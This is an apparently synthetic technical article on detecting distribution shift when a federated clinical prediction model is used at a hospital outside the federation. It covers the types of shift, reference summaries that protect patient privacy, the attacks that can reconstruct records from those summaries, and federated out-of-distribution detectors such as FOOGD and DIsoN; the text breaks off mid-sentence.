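# Detecting distribution shift when a federated clinical model is used at a hospital that did not help train it

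## Federated clinical models and hospitals outside the federation

A clinical prediction model uses what a hospital records about a patient (age, vital signs, blood tests, sometimes an image) to estimate the probability of an outcome such as pneumonia, kidney injury or death. Such models tend to improve when trained on more patients, and more varied patients, than any one hospital treats, but privacy law and hospital policy often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. Federated learning trains one model across several hospitals, which share only the model's internal numbers and keep their own patient records. These hospitals form a federation.

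Hospitals that contributed no training data may also want to use the model once it is trained. These outside hospitals may treat older or sicker people, own different scanners, or have different habits for ordering blood tests. Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes in training and in use. Some shifts leave the predictions as good as before while others make them dangerous, and an outside hospital usually has little evidence about which kind it faces.

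### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm began with phones. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated averaging as a way to train models on data that stayed on users' devices, and hospitals now use it in much the same form. A round begins when a central server sends the current weights $w_t$ (the adjustable numbers that determine a neural network's output) to each of $K$ hospitals. Hospital $k$ then trains the model on its own $n_k$ patients. It takes a small batch $b$ of records, computes how the prediction error $\ell$ changes with each weight, moves the weights a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this for one or more passes through its data. In symbols, each step is $w \leftarrow w - \eta\nabla\ell(w;b)$. The hospital returns its changed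 weights, and the server averages them in proportion to sample size:

$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k},\qquad n=\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k$$

The average is sent out again as the common starting point for the next round, which matters for the quality of the next average. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks gave a poor result when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, the average had a lower error than either original network.

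In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, Ren, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model across two Florida hospitals, using 51,953 operations in Gainesville and 18,502 in Jacksonville. By the formula above, Gainesville supplies 74% of each average and Jacksonville 26%. The procedure doesn't need elaborate software. In *FedMann*, a feasibility study on multiple myeloma, two sites coordinated three rounds by hand and stopped because the model did no better on one site's test patients after the first round.

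### What an outside hospital receives

If an outside hospital gets anything, it is usually the final weights and the code to run them. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues are preparing one federated framework, FL-Net, for ten hospitals in nine countries (*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, 2026). In FL-Net, the request that opens a training project specifies whether the finished model will be public or stay with the participants, who must all consent to publication. A published model links to its project's history, including the variables and software versions, but comes with no patient records.

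The outside hospital has no sample of training patients to compare with its own patients. At first it has no outcome data either. It can run the model from the day it receives it, but it learns which patients fell ill only later, and it needs a fair number of cases before it can estimate the model's accuracy.

Preprocessing can leave a less visible gap. Ren and colleagues had each hospital fill in missing values with its own median and standardise each continuous variable by subtracting the local mean and dividing by the local standard deviation. A hospital that receives only the weights must then decide whose mean and standard deviation to use. If it uses its own, a laboratory value that is average there enters the model as zero, even if the same value would have been alarming in the federation. Local standardisation therefore removes part of the shift from the inputs, although the patients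 still differ.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Take a hypothetical Hospital H, a district hospital. A federation of university hospitals has trained a model for adults who come to the emergency department with a cough. From age, temperature, oxygen saturation and C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation), it estimates the probability of pneumonia. Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the outcome, with $y=1$ for pneumonia. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

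$$P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

The types of shift differ in which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. Hospital H lies among retirement towns, so its patients are older, but an 82-year-old with a given temperature, saturation and CRP has the same risk there as elsewhere. The model's predictions remain correct wherever it fitted the federation's elderly patients well, but if the federation had few of them, the model is extrapolating.

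Under prevalence shift, also called label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ does not. Suppose a winter epidemic raises the share of H's coughing patients who have pneumonia from the federation's 10% to 20%, while people with pneumonia look just as they always did. The correct risk for every patient then rises by a fixed factor in the odds. With $\pi_F$ and $\pi_H$ for the two prevalences,

$$\frac{P_H(y=1\mid x)}{P_H(y=0\mid x)}=\frac{P_F(y=1\mid x)}{P_F(y=0\mid x)}\times\frac{\pi_H/(1-\pi_H)}{\pi_F/(1-\pi_F)}$$

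The factor here is 2.25, so a patient whose predicted risk is 30% has an actual risk of about 49%. The ranking of patients is unchanged, but every predicted probability is too low.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$ itself. Family doctors around H prescribe antibiotics before referring patients, so patients with pneumonia arrive with milder fevers and lower CRP. A reading that indicated a viral cold in the federation may therefore indicate partly treated pneumonia at H. Prevalence shift also changes $P(y\mid x)$, but by the same factor for everyone, as the formula shows, whereas concept shift can raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others. Concept shift can also leave $P(x)$ unchanged, so comparing inputs alone cannot rule it out, however sensitive the comparison.

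These definitions largely follow *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025). Differences between real hospitals mix these types of shift. The two Florida hospitals belong to one university system, yet their surgical patients differed in average age (52 in Jacksonville, 57 in Gainesville), Medicaid coverage (40% against 16%) and the share of operations that led to neurological complications (12% against 17%). In Gainesville, the rate of every complication except death in hospital also changed significantly between the earlier training period and the later test period. For imaging, *Federated Learning for Large Models in Medical Imaging* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds scanner hardware, radiation dose and tissue staining to the causes of shift, along with specialist hospitals that concentrate particular diseases.

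### Mapping errors

Some differences between H and the federation come from how the data are recorded rather than from the patients. For example, the federation may have recorded CRP in milligrams per litre while H's laboratory reports milligrams per decilitre, which makes every CRP value at H ten times too small. H's diagnosis codes may come from another edition of the code book, or its database may store a missing temperature as 0. The hospital should repair these mapping errors before it runs any statistical test. A test would flag CRP, but that would not be evidence that H's patients differ. If H responded by training the model further on the wrong units, the adapted model would fail once somebody corrected the export.

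*MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023), a guide to running machine learning in healthcare, recommends converting records to a common data model (a shared format for names, codes and types), then checking them for completeness, conformance and plausibility and having clinicians review the result. FL-Net builds much of this into its import step. Each variable has a clinical definition, a permitted format and a permitted range, and the software rejects any value that breaks these rules. Süwer and colleagues imported every record they tried from two public American datasets, including versions they had altered to imitate different codings and missing-value conventions. This is encouraging, but a live hospital database will contain problems they did not simulate. Range checks can also miss unit errors. If a hospital records CRP in milligrams per decilitre, a value of 8 is still within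 the permitted range for milligrams per litre. The error shows only in the whole column, where the median is a tenth of what clinicians expect.

Missing tests are harder to classify. If H measured CRP and the export lost it, that is a mapping error. If H's doctors order CRP only for patients who look very ill, the missing value carries real information about the patient and local habits, and needs no repair. Many models use such information. Ren and colleagues' model has "presence" inputs that record whether a value was measured or filled in, but these carry no signal at a hospital that tests everyone. Using an intensive-care database, Jeanselme and colleagues trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests in a different pattern. A model that explicitly predicted which tests would be done, and when, held up better than models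 that ignored the ordering process, so the common advice to discard such patterns to make a model more portable did not hold in that dataset. However, in a comparison of a European university hospital with an American intensive-care database, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* traced part of the loss in transfer to features that reflected how each hospital collected data.

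A different scanner or laboratory analyser belongs with the real shifts, since no conversion table undoes it.

### An unusual hospital and an unusual patient

Shift detection at Hospital H can mean checking whether its patients, as a group, come from the same distribution as the federation's, or checking whether an individual patient is unlike anyone in the training data. The two checks can give different results.

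Suppose the federation's patients average 62 years of age and hospital H's average 71. A few hundred records will show the difference clearly, even though the federation treated many 71-year-olds and none of H's patients is individually unusual. If H's population instead matches the federation's exactly and a man arrives who has had a lung removed, comparing the two populations will not flag him, even though the model has no basis for a prediction about him.

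Group tests and single-patient scores also differ in their errors. A group test gives one result for a whole batch and becomes more sensitive as the batch grows. A single-patient score gives a result for each patient, so it can't gain sensitivity by averaging over a batch. If H sets its threshold so that 5% of the federation's own patients exceed it, then 5% of H's patients will exceed it even when there is no shift, which means 100 false alarms for every 2,000 patients.

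### Measuring performance

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-case. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so doubling every risk leaves it unchanged.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. To measure it, analysts fit

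$$\operatorname{logit}P(y=1)=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}(\hat p),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's predicted risk. The slope $b$ should be 1. A value below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. The intercept $a$, which analysts usually estimate with $b$ held at 1, should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk on average. The Brier score is the mean of $(\hat p-y)^2$, so lower is better. It mixes ranking with calibration and depends on prevalence: giving everyone the average risk scores 0.09 where 10% have the outcome and 0.16 where 20% do.

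These measures can give conflicting results, as *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* shows for a model of medication discrepancies in 328 dialysis patients at four centres. Each centre in turn was used to test a model built on the other three. At one centre, AUROC was 0.462, worse than chance, and the Brier score was 0.194. Another had a better AUROC, 0.773, but a worse Brier score, 0.216, because the predicted risks were far too high (intercept −2.869). These figures are rough because the two centres had only 70 and 77 patients, but a hospital that checked only AUROC would have approved the second model and missed its overestimated risks.

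For scores that flag unfamiliar patients, researchers often report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Usually the familiar class is positive, so the threshold is set to pass 95% of training-like patients, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar patients who also pass. A lower value is better. Some researchers instead treat the unfamiliar class as positive, which makes FPR95 the share of ordinary patients flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Researchers also report AUROC for these scores, where it measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar patients, not how well the clinical model separates sick patients from healthy ones.

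### Why more hospitals guarantee nothing about the next one

Training in several hospitals widens the range of ages, diseases and machines that the model covers, and that is a real advantage. But federated averaging minimises

$$f(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}F_k(w)$$

where $F_k(w)$ is the average error at hospital $k$. Hospital H has no term in the sum. Even a participant can fare badly if it is small, because its term hardly counts.

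In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) define the participation gap as the difference in expected error between non-participants and participants. To measure it, they hold out all the data from some participants and part of the data from the rest, which separates the effect of unfamiliar sources from that of unfamiliar records. They found clear gaps in six image and text tasks, none of them clinical. Most existing theoretical analyses concern new data from participants, according to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025).

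Yuan and colleagues assume that participants and non-participants are drawn from one larger population. This assumption is plausible for millions of phones but much less so for five university hospitals that chose to work together. They also found that the gap nearly vanished when they divided a handwriting dataset artificially by label instead of by writer, which is a reason to distrust simulated federations. Süwer and colleagues, for instance, tested on 26 "unseen clinics" that were equal slices of a single dataset. The federated model's AUROC on these slices was 0.603 with 10 training sites and 0.597 with 50. This result shows that the software works but gives little evidence about new hospitals.

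Tests at real centres give mixed results. In *Prediction of severe sepsis-associated acute kidney injury incorporating immune-inflammatory profiles*, a model of severe kidney injury in sepsis kept an AUROC between 0.875 and 0.951 at each of five held-out centres. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* reports that a set of models that predict which hospitalised children will need intensive care did very well on independent data from many institutions but much worse at one new hospital. The paper attributes the drop mainly to the outcome, since admission to intensive care depends on free beds, nursing capacity and local protocols. This is concept shift, and data from more hospitals would not have removed it. Models built at the new hospital by the same method performed excellently.

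Those models were trained on pooled records, but federated models have the same problem. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Privacy‐Preserving Federated Models for Predicting Postoperative Delirium and Acute Kidney Injury*, found that theirs overestimated delirium at a fifth hospital. Cacciatore and colleagues (2025) built a tool to identify diabetes centres too different for their federated model to serve. The hospitals most likely to use a model trained elsewhere are probably small. In a study of 21 Brazilian hospitals, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) found that the substantial gains from federation were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. All 21 had taken part in training, however, so a small outside hospital can't assume that it would gain as much.

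### The order of the decisions

Once Hospital H has repaired its mapping errors, it needs a reference summary of the training data to compare its patients with, and only the federation can supply one. H can then run a group test on a batch of its patients and compute an out-of-distribution score for each patient. If either raises an alarm, H has the harder task of determining whether the shift is harmful, meaning that it worsens a named measure such as AUROC or calibration. Until outcomes arrive, H can only estimate this, under assumptions about which type of shift it faces. Once they arrive, H can adjust the output risks to local outcome rates (recalibration) or train the weights further on its own patients (fine-tuning). H can withhold predictions for one patient or for everyone at any stage, and it may have to decide on this first, because it must choose whether to switch the model on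 before it has the outcomes that would justify doing so.

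## Comparing patients with training data that cannot leave the hospitals

The federation can let Hospital H compare its patients with the training data in three ways, without any training records leaving the hospitals. It can publish a few summary statistics about its patients. It can train a second model that estimates how common each kind of patient was in the training data, and send it out with the clinical model. Or it can release neither and run a comparison service that H contacts for each patient it wants to check.

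| | What H receives | What could leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released summaries | Counts, means and covariances | Records from small hospitals | One calculation per hospital |
| Released density or score model | A model that rates how typical a patient is | Whatever an attacker can extract from the model's parameters | Extra federated training |
| Remote comparison | A result for each patient | H's own patient, through the updates H sends | Seconds to minutes per patient, with the data holder always online |

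### Exact summaries from counts and sums

Suppose hospital $k$ holds $n_k$ patients and writes patient $i$'s inputs as a vector $x_{ki}$. The hospital computes its patient count, the sum of the vectors and the sum of their products:

$$n_k,\qquad s_k=\sum_i x_{ki},\qquad Q_k=\sum_i x_{ki}x_{ki}^{\top}$$

The federation adds these up across hospitals to get $n$, $s$ and $Q$. The pooled mean is $\mu=s/n$, and multiplying out the definition of the covariance gives

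$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k,i}(x_{ki}-\mu)(x_{ki}-\mu)^{\top}=\frac{Q}{n}-\mu\mu^{\top}$$

because each of the two cross terms contributes $-\mu\mu^{\top}$ and the last term adds one back. There is no approximation here. A pooled file of all the records would give the same mean and covariance.

Each hospital has to send its summary statistics only once. *Linear mixed modelling of federated data* (2024) shows, using 15,068 patient records from 70 clinics of a children's hospital, that a mean, a covariance and a sample size from each site are enough to fit a regression model. DataSHIELD, an open-source system for federated analysis, returns summary statistics without exposing individual records. However, a review of such systems in *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that DataSHIELD has no disclosure controls specific to each site, especially at patient level.

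The hospitals should compute the totals before any local standardisation. Otherwise every hospital reports a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the summary no longer shows how they differ. The hospitals also need a separate count for each variable and each pair of variables, because no hospital measures every variable in every patient. These counts also show H how often the federation ordered each test.

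For images, the hospitals can apply the same formulas to the representation, the vector of features that a neural network computes before its final prediction layer.

Means and covariances don't fully describe heavily skewed variables such as CRP, and two populations can share both while having very differently shaped distributions. Histograms with agreed bins would capture some of the missing information, and hospitals can add them up in the same way. Tests that compare individual records with one another, such as maximum mean discrepancy, usually need more than these totals.

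### Pooled and per-hospital references

Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each, and a laboratory value averages 1.0 at the first and 2.0 at the second, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at both. The values sum to 1,000 and 2,000, and their squares sum to 1,040 and 4,040. The pooled mean is therefore 1.5, the pooled variance is $5{,}080/2{,}000-1.5^2=0.29$, and the pooled standard deviation is 0.54.

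A patient with a value of 1.5 arrives at Hospital H. This patient is exactly average by the pooled reference but 2.5 standard deviations from the mean of each training hospital. If the values follow a normal distribution, only about 1.2% of each training hospital's patients are that far from its mean. The pooled reference also ranks patients wrongly, because a patient at 1.0, who is typical of the first hospital, is 0.93 standard deviations from the pooled mean and so looks less familiar than the patient at 1.5.

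The same thing can happen to a whole hospital. If H's patients averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.54, they would match the pooled mean and variance exactly, even though many would have values rare in both training hospitals.

A rearrangement of the covariance formula, which *Geometric Knowledge-Guided Localized Global Distribution Alignment for Federated Learning* (2025) uses for image features, shows where the problem comes from:

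$$\Sigma=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\Sigma_k+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^{\top}$$

The left-hand sum is the variation among patients within hospitals, and the right-hand sum is the variation between hospital means. In the example they are 0.04 and 0.25, so most of the pooled variation comes from differences between hospitals. If the two means had been 1.0 and 1.1, the between-hospital part would have been only 0.0025, and the pooled reference would have done no harm. A federation can calculate both parts for every variable before it decides what to release.

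If the between-hospital part is large, H should measure each patient's distance to every hospital separately and keep the smallest. The federation has to set the alarm threshold from the same smallest distances, calculated for its own patients, because the minimum over ten hospitals is usually lower than the distance to a given hospital.

Per-hospital references catch the patient at 1.5, but they reveal more about each hospital than pooled totals do. Hospitals can encrypt their sums so that a server can add them without reading them, and only the totals become visible. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) mentions earlier work that combines single-transmission methods with this kind of encryption. But H can't measure its distance from each hospital without seeing that hospital's figures, and anyone can then read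 the hospital's case mix from them, which exposes the small hospitals.

### How a summary can give patients away

Hanada and colleagues describe a clinic with three patients and three yes/no variables: a positive COVID-19 test, male sex, and testing at a drive-through. The clinic releases only its matrix of sums of products, which is

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal shows one positive test, one man and no drive-through patients. The off-diagonal entry for men who tested positive is zero, so the positive patient is not the man. Only one set of three records fits these numbers, so a neighbour who knows that the man visited this clinic learns that he tested negative.

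In simulations with 2 to 20 patients and up to ten such variables, Hanada and colleagues often recovered the whole table of records from the exact matrix, particularly when there were few patients. A multicentre medical study may include sites with only a handful of patients each.

Large hospitals face a different danger if they answer queries instead of publishing a fixed summary. Huth, Arruda and colleagues (2023), in *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks*, attacked systems that let an analyst upload a column of numbers and ask for its covariance with a patient variable. Each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown patient values:

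$$\operatorname{Cov}(x,y_i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\,y_i^{\top}x-\frac{n}{n-1}\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y}_i$$

Here $x$ holds the $n$ patients' values and $y_i$ is the uploaded column. After $n$ different uploads, the analyst has $n$ equations and can solve for every patient's value. Huth and colleagues tried this in DataSHIELD on 250 body-mass-index values from a synthetic dataset and recovered them with a maximum error of $2\times10^{-12}$.

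DataSHIELD refuses to compute covariances for six or fewer patients. That rule protects patients against a single request, but the attack uses many permitted requests. Adding random noise to the answers didn't stop it either, because Huth and colleagues could repeat the attack and average the noise away. A federation is therefore safer publishing one fixed file than giving H a live interface to the same statistics.

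Opinions differ on how much privacy risk a single covariance matrix poses. *Geometric Knowledge-Guided Localized Global Distribution Alignment for Federated Learning* argues that the risk is low because its server sends out only the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the pooled matrix (the directions in which the data vary, and how much they vary along each), which encode no individual samples. This argument is reasonable for thousands of patients with continuous measurements, but it fails for the three-patient clinic because anyone who has both the eigenvectors and the eigenvalues can rebuild the matrix.

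The same paper treats the usually low rank of covariance matrices as a protection. Low rank means that the data vary in far fewer directions than there are variables. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for gene-expression data, gives a reason to doubt this protection. In its simulated consortia, an attacker's ability to tell whether a given person had been included in the training data depended mainly on the data's rank regime. Adding public data or reducing the number of dimensions lowered the risk substantially, and both changes raise the number of records relative to the number of variables. Having many variables and few patients therefore appears to increase the risk.

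### The price of added noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from a release. The hospital adds random noise so that the release would be almost as probable if one patient's record had been different. Formally, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible releases,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

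where $M$ is the noisy calculation. A smaller $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$ means stronger protection. One way to achieve this is to add normally distributed noise to every entry of the summary, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_{DP}=\frac{\Delta_F\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\Delta_F$ is the most that one patient's record can change the summary. Hanada and colleagues show that for the sums of products of $p$ yes/no variables, $\Delta_F$ is at most $2p$. For laboratory values, the hospital must first set a permitted range and clip values outside it, because otherwise one patient with an extreme value could change the summary without limit. Clipping is a drawback for shift detection because it alters the extreme values, which matter for detecting shift.

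With ten yes/no variables, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the formula gives a standard deviation of 62 patients on every count. For a hospital of 1,000 patients, this is an error of about six percentage points in every proportion, which is larger than the difference in neurological complications between the two Florida hospitals. For a hospital of 50,000, it is about a tenth of a percentage point. If the hospital releases only the ten counts, without the products needed to calculate correlations between variables, one patient can change the release by at most $\sqrt{10}$, and the noise falls to about 10 patients.

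Hanada and colleagues report that the noise does much less harm, but the $\varepsilon_0$ they quote understates the total $\varepsilon$. They multiply $\varepsilon_0$ by $2p$, so with three yes/no variables the setting they describe as stringent, $\varepsilon_0=4$, corresponds to $\varepsilon=24$. The formal guarantee then allows a release to be about 26 billion times more probable with one patient's record than with a different one in its place, which is very weak protection. The noise at this setting has a standard deviation of 0.78 (again with $\delta=0.01$). The real evidence of protection is that this noise reduced exact reconstruction of a small site's table to nearly zero in their simulations.

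The number of sites also matters, because noise averages out over many sites. When Hanada and colleagues fitted regressions to noisy summaries from 20 simulated sites at $\varepsilon_0=8$, the reported standard errors were about 1,200 times too large. With 200 sites they were correct. On real COVID-19 tests from 88 clinics, the standard errors grew by less than half even at $\varepsilon_0=4$. Most of the simulated sites had ten patients or fewer, so a federation of five large hospitals would do better than the 20-site result suggests, but five sites are too few to rely on averaging to remove the noise.

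The noise can also distort distances that use the inverse of the covariance matrix, such as the Mahalanobis distance. These distances divide by the variance in each direction, and where that variance is small, the noise can be much larger. H's test must allow for the noise too, or a large enough batch of patients will produce an alarm caused by the noise alone.

For a model with a few dozen inputs, a reasonable release would have a separate reference for each large hospital and one merged reference for the small ones. The federation would add the noise once and publish a single file. H would lose some sensitivity to patients who resemble those at only one small hospital, which seems acceptable given how easily a small hospital's records can leak.

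### Releasing a density model

A density model assigns a high value to common kinds of patients and a low value to rare ones. The simplest candidate is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. In the two-hospital example, a mixture of two curves centred on 1.0 and 2.0 gives the patient at 1.5 about an eleventh of the density of a patient at 1.0, so it identifies the patient at 1.5 as unusual, which the pooled mean did not. Each curve can also describe a group of similar patients from several hospitals instead of the patients at one hospital.

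In *Parametric Feature Transfer* (2024), each participant fits a Gaussian mixture to its image representations and sends it once. How much it sends depends on the type of Gaussian. For a representation of 512 numbers, each Gaussian has about 132,000 parameters with a full covariance matrix, 1,024 if it ignores correlations, and 513 if it has equal spread in all directions.

*Federated Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) then merges the local mixtures into one shared mixture, using artificial data generated from them. On six datasets with 20 to 320 participants, the shared mixture detected anomalies almost as well as a model trained on pooled data. The paper leaves privacy attacks for later work. They deserve attention because a bell curve fitted to only four patients with a rare disease could reveal information about those patients.

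### FOOGD and the score norm

*FOOGD* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) does not assume that data form bell curves. It trains a neural network to learn the slope of the log density, $\nabla_z\log p(z)$, instead of the density itself. Statisticians call this slope the score function. At any location $z$, it is an arrow pointing towards more common data, unlike an out-of-distribution score, which is a single number.

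Each participant, or client, passes its images through the shared feature extractor to obtain representations $z$. It then adds random noise $v$ to each one, $\tilde z=z+\sigma v$, and trains a small network $s_\theta$ to output $-v/\sigma$, which points from $\tilde z$ back to $z$. A network that does this well for small $\sigma$ has learned the score function.

The training is unreliable in regions where a client has little data. To correct this, the client generates artificial representations by starting from random points and moving them in the directions the score network has learned, with some added randomness. It then penalises the network for differences between the artificial and real representations, measured by maximum mean discrepancy.

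After each round the server combines the clients' score networks and feature extractors by federated averaging. The averaging must be repeated, because if the two hospitals in the laboratory example trained exact score functions separately and averaged them only once, the result would be the score function of a single bell curve centred on 1.5, where neither hospital has many patients.

The final detector is the length of the arrow. FOOGD flags an image $x$ when

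$$\lVert s_\theta(f(x))\rVert>\text{threshold}$$

where $f$ is the feature extractor. Near the peak of the density the slope is almost flat and the arrow is short. For a single bell curve the arrow grows steadily with distance from the centre. H can compute it for each patient on its own computer, without contacting the federation again.

The laboratory example shows a weakness in this detector. The density is low halfway between two equal peaks, but its slope there is zero, so the patient at 1.5 gets an arrow of length zero and looks as familiar as possible. A density model handles this case correctly because it measures the low density directly. The affected region is narrow. By calculation, patients between about 1.46 and 1.54 would look no stranger than someone one standard deviation from their own hospital's mean. A patient is less likely to land on such a point in a representation with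 hundreds of dimensions.

Liao and colleagues tested FOOGD with ten clients on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are standard collections of small photographs. The unfamiliar images came from other collections, such as house numbers and textures. None of the data were clinical. With CIFAR-10 split very unevenly among clients, detection AUROC on one of the unfamiliar collections rose from 58.1% for ordinary federated averaging to 91.2% with FOOGD. Adding only the score network, with the original classifier unchanged, already raised AUROC to 88.5%. A federation could therefore add such a detector to a finished clinical model without retraining it.

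The rest of FOOGD is less suited to an outside hospital. Its other component trains the feature extractor to give altered versions of an image (a stand-in for covariate shift) similar representations to the original. This improves classification of altered images, but it may also hide the differences that H wants to detect, such as those from another scanner. FOOGD's detector is designed to detect new kinds of object, not familiar objects photographed differently. In a test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Liao and colleagues left out one client's entire style of image, which resembles H's situation. However, they reported classification accuracy for this test, not whether the detector detected the left-out style.

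On privacy, they argue that reconstructing data from the score network would be extremely difficult, and they leave differential privacy to future work.

### Other federated detectors

An earlier detector, *FedOSS* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2023), did use medical images. It is a federated classifier with an extra output for "unknown disease". No hospital has examples of unknown diseases, so each one makes them by finding images on which the hospitals' classifiers disagree and altering these until they no longer resemble any known disease. The hospitals then pool descriptions of the altered images and use them to generate more examples. Zhu and colleagues report better results than competing methods on public medical datasets. However, the extra output is intended for diseases missing from the training data, so a hospital whose patients are older but have the usual diseases might not trigger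 it.

*FedSDWC* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came after FOOGD and presents a method that separates stable features, such as an object's shape, from changeable ones, such as its background, and lets the changeable ones weakly influence the prediction. The researchers used the same photograph collections and claimed the best detection results, but they included FOOGD only in their classification table and left it out of their detection table.

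The two papers can be compared directly because they report identical figures for the older methods. FedSDWC's AUROC (87.7% to 88.8%) is below that of FOOGD's stronger version (88.7% to 94.6%) on all five collections of unfamiliar images. The stronger version adds FOOGD to a method that adapts the model to each client. FedSDWC is slightly ahead by FPR95 on two of the five collections. These results are hard to call progress in detection. Huang and colleagues name healthcare only as a future application.

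### DIsoN: asking how hard a scan is to separate

Decentralized Isolation Networks, or *DIsoN* (Wagner, Saha and colleagues, 2025), compare a patient's scan with the original training images without moving either. The method is based on the idea that an unusual scan is easy to tell apart from the training data. For each new scan, it trains a separate classifier to distinguish that scan from the training data and measures how long this takes.

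The classifier begins as a copy of the clinical model's feature extractor with a new, random output layer. In each round, the holder of the training data trains it to output 0 for its images, while the outside hospital trains its own copy to output 1 for the single new scan. The hospital sends its weights back, and the data holder averages the two copies:

$$\theta^{(r+1)}=\alpha\,\theta_S^{(r)}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_T^{(r)}$$

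Here $\theta_S$ comes from the data holder (the source), $\theta_T$ from the hospital (the target), and $\alpha=0.8$. If each side takes one plain gradient step per round, the average equals a step on a combined batch with several copies of the new scan. With 16 training images in the batch, $\alpha=0.8$ corresponds to four copies. Wagner and colleagues let each side take many steps per round to save communication, so the match is approximate.

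Training stops once the classifier has recognised the new scan five times in a row and also classifies at least 85% of the training images correctly. The number of rounds this takes is the out-of-distribution score, and a lower score means the scan is less like the training data. If the classifier hasn't succeeded after 100 or 300 rounds, depending on the dataset, the scan gets the maximum score.

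A neural network can quickly memorise a single image, which would make every scan look unfamiliar. To prevent this, both sides randomly rotate, crop or recolour their images during training. On skin images, these changes raised AUROC by almost 14 percentage points.

With class conditioning, the hospital runs the clinical model on the new scan and sends the predicted class to the data holder, which then trains only on images of that class. A benign lesion should be hard to separate from other benign lesions, even if it is easy to separate from melanomas. Across three datasets, class conditioning lowered average FPR95 from 67.4% to 56.2% and raised average AUROC from 78.3% to 79.5%, though AUROC on ultrasound fell slightly. The comparison depends on the predicted class, which may be wrong for the shifted scans it is meant to detect.

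### What DIsoN detected

Three of the tests used artefacts as the unfamiliar feature. DIsoN with class conditioning reached an AUROC of 83.9% for pacemakers in chest X-rays, 88.0% for rulers in skin photographs and 66.6% for text on breast ultrasound scans. AUROC averaged 79.5% and FPR95 averaged 56.2%, so on average more than half of the images with artefacts passed as ordinary. The ultrasound figure is rough because there were only 56 ordinary test images, so the 95% threshold depends on about three of them.

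The histopathology tests are closer to the situation at an outside hospital. The training images showed one kind of tumour tissue, and the "near" shifts came from other cancer types, species, staining protocols and scanners. On these shifts, AUROC averaged 69.0%, ranging from 59.6% on the hardest of the seven sets to 79.3% on the easiest. The 95% threshold let through 80.9% of the unfamiliar images. AUROC rose to 98.3% on images with completely different stains and medical applications. DIsoN therefore detects completely different images very well, but is much weaker at detecting the moderate differences that may exist between hospitals' slides.

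Wagner and colleagues argue that summaries can't capture everything in the training data, and their comparison partly supports this. A detector based on class means and covariances of the ordinary clinical model's representations averaged 63.0% on the artefact tasks. But the same kind of detector reached 74.0% when they first trained the clinical model with CIDER, a method that draws images of the same class together in the representation. On the completely different histopathology images, PALM, a similar method, scored 99.4% and beat DIsoN. A federation that can choose how it trains its model could therefore get much of DIsoN's benefit from a summary that it releases once.

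That option is attractive because DIsoN is slow. Each scan takes between 40 seconds and 4 minutes, so a department with 200 scans a day could need more than 13 hours of computing. Ordinary scans take the longest because they are the hardest to separate from the training data. The network that Wagner and colleagues used has about 11 million weights, or 45 megabytes. Both sites must send a copy in each round, so a scan that needs 100 rounds requires them to transfer about 9 gigabytes.

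The privacy risk also moves to the outside hospital. It produces each update by training on a single scan, and the data holder knows the starting weights. Huth and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers rebuilt images from shared training gradients, and an update based on one image contains no other patients' data to obscure it. The random rotations and crops may blur the reconstructed image. Wagner and colleagues exchange only weights, but they report no attempt to reconstruct a scan from them.

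### Extending DIsoN to a federation

Wagner and colleagues tested DIsoN with one data holder. In a federation the training images sit in $K$ hospitals, and the averaging step would have to become

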